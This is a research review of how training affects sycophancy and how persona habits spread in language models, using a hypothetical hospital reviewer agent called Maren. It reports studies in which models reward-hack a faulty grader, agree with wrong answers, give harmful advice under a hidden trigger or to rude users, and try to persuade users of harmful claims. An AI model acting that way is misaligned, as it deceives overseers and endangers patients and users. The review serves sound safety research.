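Ma and colleagues drew this distinction in training as well as testing. They used preference training to teach four small models to keep right answers under unsupported pressure, to correct wrong answers after reading a reference note, or to do both. On fact-checking questions, training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure lowered its capitulation rate by 32.9 points but also lowered its correction rate by 53.7 points.

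Training on both kinds of example improved both behaviours in nine of 16 combinations of model and question set. It helped Qwen3 8B least, which had abandoned only 17.1% of its right answers before training. After training, Qwen3 8B capitulated more often on three of the four question sets. An agent that already resists pressure well may therefore be better off without this training.

The researchers also found that many of the same internal components drive both sycophancy and self-correction, which would make it hard to change one without the other. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that the link depends partly on how much a model can write. When models had to stop before they finished reasoning, the two behaviours looked like a single tendency to change the answer. When models had enough room to finish, the behaviours became distinct, and self-correction was the larger effect.

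Short replies may therefore have exaggerated the trade-off in other experiments. Tan and colleagues took a single letter as the model's answer, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues limited most replies to 80 tokens (about 60 words). Before retraining Maren, the hospital should check whether she does better when she can reason in full.

### Fine-tuning on resistance alone

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. Each model faced up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer through repetition, logic, or appeals to credibility or emotion. They also varied the messages' source (a member of the model's own group or a supervisor) and wording (polite or full of statistics), as well as the model's system prompt (low self-esteem or confirmation bias).

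No strategy worked best on every model. A low self-esteem prompt lowered by about 19 percentage points the share of correct answers that GPT-4o-mini kept, but attributing the argument to an authority made Mistral 7B more resistant. The models were most vulnerable on medical questions, where they kept an average of about 18% of their correct answers without any special strategy, compared with about 44% on general knowledge.

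Asking a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer usually made it easier to persuade. Models kept fewer right answers in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, and the share GPT-4o-mini kept fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points. Mistral 7B kept more on general knowledge, where its share rose from 8.9% to 45.2%. The hospital should test any confidence rating it adds to Maren's reviews, since the rating could make her easier to persuade.

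#### Which models improved

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 400 examples of questions on which persuasion had succeeded. The table shows the share of correct answers that five of the models kept.

| Model | No intervention | Prompt to hold firm | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
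| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning also helped Qwen 2.5 72B, though the paper's figures for that model differ between tables. The prompt did better than fine-tuning on three of the five models shown and achieved most of fine-tuning's gain on the other two, so it's worth trying first. GPT-4o-mini may have improved more partly because the researchers trained it through OpenAI's service and used a different method for the other models.

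#### Why the examples may teach stubbornness

Every training response follows one template. It states the correct answer, names the persuasive tactic, dismisses the argument as rhetoric and ends with "I maintain my answer". The argument always supports the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, so a model could fit every example by giving the answer the argument opposes, without judging the argument.

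The template also applies the label "statistics manipulation" to arguments that use numbers. A Maren trained this way might apply that label to a doctor's new blood test.

The paper doesn't test whether its fine-tuned models can still accept corrections. It checks that they still answer correctly when nobody argues with them, but it never gives a true argument to a model that is wrong. This gap matters because both resist-only models from Stengel-Eskin, Tan and their colleagues lost most of their ability to accept corrections.

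### Changing attention instead of weights

A developer with access to a model's internals could try a method that requires no further training. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, first ask the model to quote the parts of a message that contain user pressure and those that contain relevant information. The software then reduces the attention the model gives to the pressure and increases the attention it gives to the information. If the quoted words receive a share $s$ of the attention, multiplying their weight by $\lambda$ changes the share to

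$s' = \dfrac{\lambda s}{1 + (\lambda - 1)s}$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, a share of 30% falls to about 4%.

The researchers tested the method on messages in which the user asserted one answer and a document supported another. On Qwen3.5 9B, the share of answers that followed the user fell from 22.5% to 5.5%, and the share that followed the document rose from 44.0% to 58.2%. However, the test counted following the document as correct even though the researchers had altered the document to support a false answer. The method could therefore lead an agent to give more weight to a study that a doctor had invented, so Maren would still need a way to check her sources.

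### Testing the repair with a persona

None of these studies trained a full persona into a model, added balanced training and measured how often the model resisted false arguments and accepted sound ones. Huang and colleagues came closest by testing their fine-tuned models with the low self-esteem prompt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini kept about 63% of its right answers under the ordinary prompt and 46% under the low self-esteem prompt. After fine-tuning, it kept about 98% and 96%, respectively. A model can therefore remain resistant when prompted with such a trait, at least in this case, but the experiment doesn't show whether it still accepts corrections.

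#### A two-by-two comparison

To find out whether balanced training would work for Maren, the hospital could train four versions of the same model.

| | No balanced training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Maren's conversations with her persona removed | The same conversations, then balanced training |
| Persona | Maren's conversations | The same conversations, then balanced training |

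The versions without balanced training should get the same number of extra training steps on the same prescriptions, but with nobody arguing, to rule out an effect of practice alone.

For either rate $r$, the following difference shows whether the persona changes the effect of balanced training:

$I = (r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{persona}}) - (r_{\text{balanced}} - r_{\text{neither}})$

A value near zero means that the repair has about the same effect with the persona as without it. These numbers are invented:

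| Version | Capitulation rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 60% |
| Balanced training only | 10% | 62% |
| Persona only | 40% | 77% |
| Both | 22% | 75% |

Balanced training lowers capitulation by 18 points with the persona and by 15 without it, so $I$ is −3 and the repair still works when the persona is present. But the agent with the Maren persona still abandons more than twice as many right answers as the balanced version without a persona, because its capitulation rate was higher before training. The hospital therefore has to check the final rates as well as $I$.

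Measuring $I$ takes about twice as many trials per version as comparing two rates, or roughly $32\,p(1-p)/\delta^2$. Detecting an $I$ of 10 points takes about 600 initially correct answers per version if the capitulation rate is near 25%, and about 770 initially wrong answers per version if the correction rate is near 60%. If the model gets a fifth of the questions wrong, collecting 770 wrong answers takes about 3,800 questions.

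#### The order of training

The hospital should probably train the persona first and the balanced responses afterwards, because later role training can undo resistance. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 8,000 ordinary dialogues in which it always played the persuader. Its probability of conceding money on the first turn of a negotiation rose from 0.14 to 0.71. The dialogues were not designed to weaken the model, and they contained almost no examples of refusing a request.

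1. Test the original model with Maren's prompt, her rule for changing an answer and enough room to reason. Stop here if both rates are good enough.
2. Train the persona and measure both rates again.
3. Add balanced training, mixed with some of the persona conversations so that she doesn't lose her character.
4. Repeat the tests of her conduct and of both rates.

A fifth version with the two kinds of training in the reverse order would show whether the order matters for this model.

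The balanced examples should include cases where the right answer changes during the conversation, which trivia questions don't provide. For example, Maren's warning may be right until a new blood test arrives, and a dose she has approved may become unsafe when a doctor mentions another drug. Including both prevents her from learning that accepting evidence always means withdrawing a warning. Other examples should show her keeping a warning when a doctor only insists or cites a study she can't find. Both answers in each preference pair should use her voice, with the tone matched to the task, so that training rewards the decision rather than the style.

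#### Results that would count as success

The repair survives the persona if four things hold:

- Maren's capitulation rate falls about as much as that of the version without a persona, and ends low enough for use on the ward.
- Her correction rate is no more than, say, 5 points below that of the balanced version without a persona.
- Her character still shows in her conduct.
- The first two results also hold for drugs and arguments absent from training, and late in long conversations.

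If both rates fall sharply, the training has made her stubborn, and the hospital should add examples of justified changes of mind. If the rates are good but her persona has weakened, the hospital should add more of the persona conversations.

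## Stopping a persona's habits from spreading to the rest of the model

Training a model to be Maren can also change how it behaves when it is not playing her. This matters if the hospital runs several agents on the same trained model, such as a medication reviewer and an assistant that books appointments. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training a little-used personality changed the answers other users received.

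ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be a playful and wise mentor. OpenAI used a reward in reinforcement learning to encourage this style, but the reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" received higher scores than other answers to the same problems.

The company had noticed the habit in November 2025, when use of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the level did not seem alarming. It found the link to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4. Nerdy responses then made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in other responses.

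The other third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with that prompt, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without it during training. Developers often fine-tune models on text that earlier models wrote, which could then spread the habit further. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

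In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that the company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex not to mention them unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the weights.

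OpenAI does not report training a second model without the reward, so its explanation is based on when and where the word appeared. A rewarded habit of agreeing with doctors could spread in the same way, and it would be harder to trace without an odd word to search for.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

A habit learned in training may appear only under the prompt used in training or under every prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that the default persona influences the model's behaviour under every other persona. In their model, if the training prompt brings out a character close to the default, training changes the default persona and the habit spreads, whereas if the character is very different, training mostly changes that character alone.

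A small experiment motivated the idea. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. When they then added a prompt to refuse such requests, the model still accepted 26.2% of them, compared with none before training. The original model accepted only 76.1% when prompted to accept everything. Both models partly kept their default behaviour despite contrary instructions, although this could also be because small models follow instructions imperfectly.

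#### Measuring spread and distance

For the main experiment, the researchers taught Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible test without solving the problem. The sycophancy training examples praised users who had solved a mathematics problem correctly, and the test measured how often the model confirmed wrong solutions. The researchers taught each model each habit under 15 system prompts, including "You are a helpful assistant", a homunculus persona, and a string of random text, which produced 120 trained models.

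They tested each model under its own training prompt and under others. If $B(s', s)$ is how often a model trained under prompt $s$ shows the habit under prompt $s'$, the narrowness of the habit is

$\Delta(s) = B(s, s) - \dfrac{1}{|S|}\displaystyle\sum_{s' \in S} B(s', s)$

where $S$ contains the other prompts, except any that ask for the habit. For example, after Qwen learned to mention goblins as "a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so narrowness was 16.6 points. A low value means that the habit spread only if the model also shows it often under the training prompt.

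The researchers measured a prompt's distance from the default persona before training. They gave the model 10,000 web texts after the prompt and averaged its internal activity at the last position of the input. With $\mu_\ell(s)$ as that average at layer $\ell$, and $s_0$ as the model's default with no system prompt added, the distance is

$d(s) = \dfrac{1}{|L|}\displaystyle\sum_{\ell \in L} \left[1 - \cos\!\big(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_0)\big)\right]$

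where $L$ is a group of middle layers. The distance is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction.

Habits stayed narrower when the model learned them under prompts further from the default persona. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that narrowness rises with similarity to the default persona. Distance leaves much of the variation unexplained, and Zhao and colleagues say it predicts only which prompts will confine a habit better than others, not how far the habit will spread.

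This should concern Maren, because Lu and colleagues found that reviewers are among the characters closest to the default persona. A hospital that trained a pirate persona instead would probably find it easier to keep that persona's habits out of its other agents.

The goblin habit fits the theory less well. When Zhao and colleagues trained it under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, narrowness was 61.9 points, so goblins seldom appeared elsewhere. The habit did spread in OpenAI's models, but the company used reinforcement learning and reused its models' outputs, while the experiment used one short round of supervised fine-tuning.

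#### Tracing the habit inside the model

The researchers used activation patching to find where in a trained model its habit arises. While the trained model read an input, they replaced its internal activity at one layer with the original model's activity on the same input. They made the replacement either at the system prompt or at the fixed marker that opens every assistant reply. If the habit weakened, the replaced activity had contributed to it.

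Patching the system prompt had a large effect on narrow goblin habits, while patching the reply marker had little. The reverse was true for the model trained as "a helpful assistant", whose habit had spread. In a reward-hacking model trained under that prompt, patching the marker at one middle layer reduced cheating from 72% to 46%. This suggests that habits that spread depend more on a part of the input that all personas share.

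#### Earlier training can widen the spread

The researchers next trained models in two stages, first with no system prompt and then under a different prompt. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins when both stages trained them to do so, averaged over three second-stage prompts.

| Training | Under the second-stage prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
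| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first stage had already made goblins appear across prompts, which accounts for much of the spread after both stages. But the second stage then added about 22 points under other prompts, even though it had almost no effect under those prompts when used alone.

A cleaner test used a different habit in each of the two stages. Teaching a harmless verbal habit about goblins in the first stage made the sycophancy learned in the second stage spread more widely, reducing its narrowness from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

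In another experiment, the first stage trained the model to respond to web text under the playful prompt as it would with no prompt. This brought the playful character closer to the default and reduced the narrowness of later sycophancy from 26.0 to 5.6 points. Aligning two unrelated characters with each other also reduced the narrowness, to 16.9 points, without moving the playful character much, so extra training of any kind may explain part of this reduction.

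These results suggest one use for the default prompt. The hospital may want every agent to resist false arguments and accept sound ones, so it could try training that behaviour without a system prompt and teaching Maren's manner with her system prompt. Nobody has tested splitting the training this way, and the training without a system prompt could also make her manner spread to the rest of the model.

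### A penalty that protects the default persona

If spread comes from changes to the default persona, keeping that persona fixed during training should confine a habit. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right]$

Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f$ is the model in training and $x$ is a user's message. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' predictions differ and is 0 when they match. The penalty applies only when there is no system prompt, so the model can still change under the training prompt.

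A simpler version, called replay, collects answers the original model gives without a system prompt and mixes them into the training data. The table shows the rates after training under "You are a helpful assistant".

| Model and habit | Training prompt: ordinary | Training prompt: replay | Other prompts: ordinary | Other prompts: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | 56.0% | 62.7% | 39.4% | 4.0% |
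| Qwen, reward hacking | 69.0% | 85.1% | 69.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama, goblins | 60.1% | 64.7% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama, reward hacking | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 25.0% |

Replay greatly reduced the spread without weakening the habit under its own prompt. It needs only extra training examples, so it may suit a hospital that fine-tunes a rented model. The researchers did not test either version on sycophancy.

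#### Stopping a habit that nobody chose

In those experiments, the training examples taught the habit directly. Reinforcement learning can also produce a habit by accident, as happened at OpenAI. The researchers reproduced this by training Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a faulty grader. The grader gave full marks if the model supplied its own empty test. The table compares their penalty with other methods under four test prompts, including one that forbids cheating.

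| Method | Cheating, range over four prompts | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Accuracy, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 38.0% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.8–54.7% | 45.4% | 43.3% |
| Standard penalty under the training prompt | 0% | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 23.3–45.1% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| Penalty under the default prompt | 0–0.2% | 44.2% | 45.1% |

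Without a penalty, the model cheated in 53.6% of answers even when the prompt told it not to. The default-persona penalty almost eliminated cheating, including under the training prompt. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model already tries, and the penalty made it less likely to try cheating.

A standard penalty also stopped the cheating, but it lost much of the accuracy gain under the programmer prompt. The accuracy comparison is less certain because accuracy varied by several points between training runs. When a prompt explained the loophole and invited the model to use it, some cheating remained, at a rate of 7.6% with the weakest penalty setting and less with stronger ones.

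Confining a habit can also hide it from testers who don't know what triggers it. In another test, the researchers trained Llama to give risky financial advice when its prompt contained a session number. Adding the penalty raised the rate of harmful answers to general questions from 57.1% to 68.8% when the number was present, and lowered it from 48.8% to 3.3% under other prompts.

### Sycophancy spreads between subjects

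A habit can also stay with one prompt and still spread from prescriptions to other topics. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* measured this by training five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to be sycophantic or unsafe in one subject and testing them in others. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed

$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$

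where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a smaller slope $\beta$ usually means less spread as the habit grows stronger. For sycophancy, the rates in the two subjects were nearly equal. Models trained on legal questions flattered users about finance, security and sport almost as much as about law.

LoRA and weight decay, which discourages large weights, barely changed the slope for unsafe advice. Training only three late layers lowered it but did not help with sycophancy. If Maren learns to flatter doctors about doses, the hospital should expect similar flattery about staffing or budgets.

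### Training objectives and inoculation prompting

A training method can affect personality differently from how it affects one particular habit. *Objective Matters* found that answers drifted towards being manipulative, narcissistic and callous after long training on mathematics, though the drift became clear only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. It occurred under supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and inoculation prompting, but was not measurable under ORPO or a KL penalty.

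ORPO trains the model to imitate the better answer and to prefer it over the worse one, which may keep the model from drifting. But at 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting. Scores on a separate test that covers truthfulness and sycophancy stayed largely stable under most methods, so drift on the darker traits does not imply that a model has become easier to persuade.

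#### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting means adding an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour during training and removing it afterwards. The instruction can account for the bad examples, so the model is under less pressure to adopt the behaviour in general. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on a problem that Maren could easily have. They trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which the model praised users' solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions were always correct, so the model saw no examples of disagreement and learned to agree with wrong solutions too.

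Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to each training message reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Training with instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly did not reduce agreement with errors, so the instruction has to name the fault the developer wants to prevent. A developer can first discard instructions that don't produce the fault in the original model, since none of those worked.

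*Objective Matters* did not find that inoculation reduced personality drift, although one passage says it does. The training answers were ordinary task solutions, so they may have contained no bad behaviour for the inoculating instructions to explain.

#### Habits that return with the right cue

Inoculation can leave the behaviour in the model, where some prompts can still trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models that looked safe after inoculation misbehaved when given harmless prompts worded like the inoculation prompt, even some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or including its reasoning in the training data, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

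Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data in which 20% of the examples contained insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to format answers as Python text. In models trained entirely on insecure code, the problem could also reappear after training on 10,000 further examples of good behaviour.

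*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the instruction only to examples that contain the fault and training on clean examples under ordinary prompts. It cites evidence that a fixed training prompt can make wanted traits depend on the prompt too. The hospital could add the instruction only to conversations in which Maren agrees too readily, but removing those conversations is simpler if enough good ones remain.

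### Habits learned from characters in stories

A persona's habits can spread to a model from text that isn't about the model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking each other for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser was insulted and then gave subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained model did the same in 16% of ordinary conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

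The model could also pick up preferences that the stories never stated. In another set of stories, the advisers' body language implied that they enjoyed or disliked spreadsheets, though their advice was good either way. Afterwards, a second model, Kimi-K2.6, chose a spreadsheet task over emotional support 66% of the time if the advisers had enjoyed spreadsheets, 16% if the advisers had disliked them and 43% if the stories were neutral.

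Characters who resembled the assistant had more influence. The researchers trained models on stories about helpful and dismissive advisers who reacted to the same trigger with different quirks, such as talking about bees or crows. The models adopted the helpful adviser's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive adviser's about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it adopted the dismissive adviser's quirk more often than the helpful one's. In stories that were otherwise alike, advisers with a mug or sweatshirt from an elite university passed on their quirk 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for advisers with one from another university.

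These results fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that habits spread more from characters similar to the default persona. They fit less well with Marks and colleagues' idea that training selects a character the model has already learned, because no familiar character talks about bees when told not to do something. The stories were artificial and were often the only training data. In tests that mixed stories with other text, simple habits still spread, but the effect of resemblance became much weaker in a model without post-training.

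Maren's training conversations should include rude doctors, and the hospital should read her replies to them with particular care. If she answers even a few insults with worse advice, the model could learn to give worse advice to any rude user. The hospital should read her reflections on her own character just as carefully, because a polite, knowledgeable reviewer is the kind of character whose habits transfer most easily.

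### Learning to persuade others

Training can also make a model more inclined to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user expressed disbelief in each of 600 claims, some true and some harmful. A judge model recorded whether Qwen2.5 7B tried to convince the user of the claim without being asked.

Fine-tuning the model on "evil" answers reliably changed how often it tried to persuade. Steering it with vectors for evil, sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts) made it show those traits but did not reliably have this effect. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy on 1,014 persuasive arguments about harmless topics, after removing the deceptive ones. The table shows how often each version tried to persuade.

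| Type of claim | Original | Trained on "evil" answers | Trained on harmless persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Weakening control of AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The "evil" version also almost stopped defending true claims, with attempts falling from 91% to 6%. The result for harmless persuasion is more relevant to Maren, whose job includes convincing doctors to heed a correct warning. Training her on persuasive arguments might make another agent on the same model argue for claims it shouldn't.

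The experiment used one small model, one training run of each kind, and a judge whose ratings no person checked. It had no control model trained on balanced answers to the same questions, so some of the change could come from learning to write one-sided replies. It measured attempts to persuade, but did not test whether anyone changed their mind or whether the trained model had become easier to persuade.

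### Persona vectors as an early warning

Testing every trait after every round of training is slow. A developer with access to the model's internals can first check whether its activity has moved along the persona vector for a trait:

$\text{shift} = (\bar{a}_{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_{\text{before}}) \cdot \dfrac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$

Here $v$ is the persona vector, and the averages come from the same questions, asked without a system prompt before and after training. A positive shift suggests that the default persona has moved towards the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that these vectors can be used to predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning.

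Lambert suggests that steering against a trait could also correct a shift after training. *Preventative steering* instead adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Like an inoculation prompt, this reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait itself.

A small shift is weak evidence of safety. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the vectors as a summary of the model's internal state, not a complete account of the mechanism. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) does not establish whether its map of a model's traits still holds after fine-tuning, so the developer should extract the vector again from the trained model and compare the two. The vectors also cover only traits that someone thought to measure, so a vector for sycophancy would probably have missed the goblin habit.

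### Checking the default persona and others

The hospital should test any habit that training might have taught Maren, wanted or not, under several prompts. These could include:

| Prompt | Example | What the habit would suggest there |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | Maren's usual instructions | The model has learned it |
| Default persona | No system prompt | The shared persona has changed |
| Unrelated characters | A journalist, a merchant, a noir detective | The habit has spread widely |
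| Similar setting | An assistant that orders stock for the pharmacy | Hospital language sets it off |
| Similar wording | Her instructions with the job or meaning changed | Phrases from training set it off |
| Prohibition | "Never withdraw a warning without new evidence" | Instructions alone can't contain it |

Each prompt needs questions on several subjects and some conversations in which the user becomes rude or upset. The original model and the same-data control should answer the same questions.

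In an invented example, training raises capitulation from 25% to 40% under Maren's prompt, and from an average of 22% to 34% under unrelated prompts. That is an increase of 15 points under her prompt and 12 points under the others, so about 80% of the effect has spread. The hospital should also check each unrelated prompt separately, since an average could hide one prompt that brings out the habit strongly.

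Detecting a rare habit takes many conversations. If a habit doesn't appear in $n$ independent conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Seeing no instances in 300 conversations therefore rules out only rates above roughly 1%, which may not be reassuring for a fault that could harm a patient.

Some spread is welcome. The hospital would probably be glad if every agent learned to keep correct answers under pressure and change wrong ones when given good evidence. If a habit of agreeing with doctors' mistakes has spread, the hospital should first look for the examples or rewards that taught it, then retrain with the original model's default answers mixed into the training data.

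If the hospital trained Maren with LoRA, it can also load the added matrices only when she is working, so that its other agents run on the original weights and are unaffected by her training. Another agent could still pick up her habits if it were trained on her conversations, so anyone planning to do that should first check the conversations for those habits.
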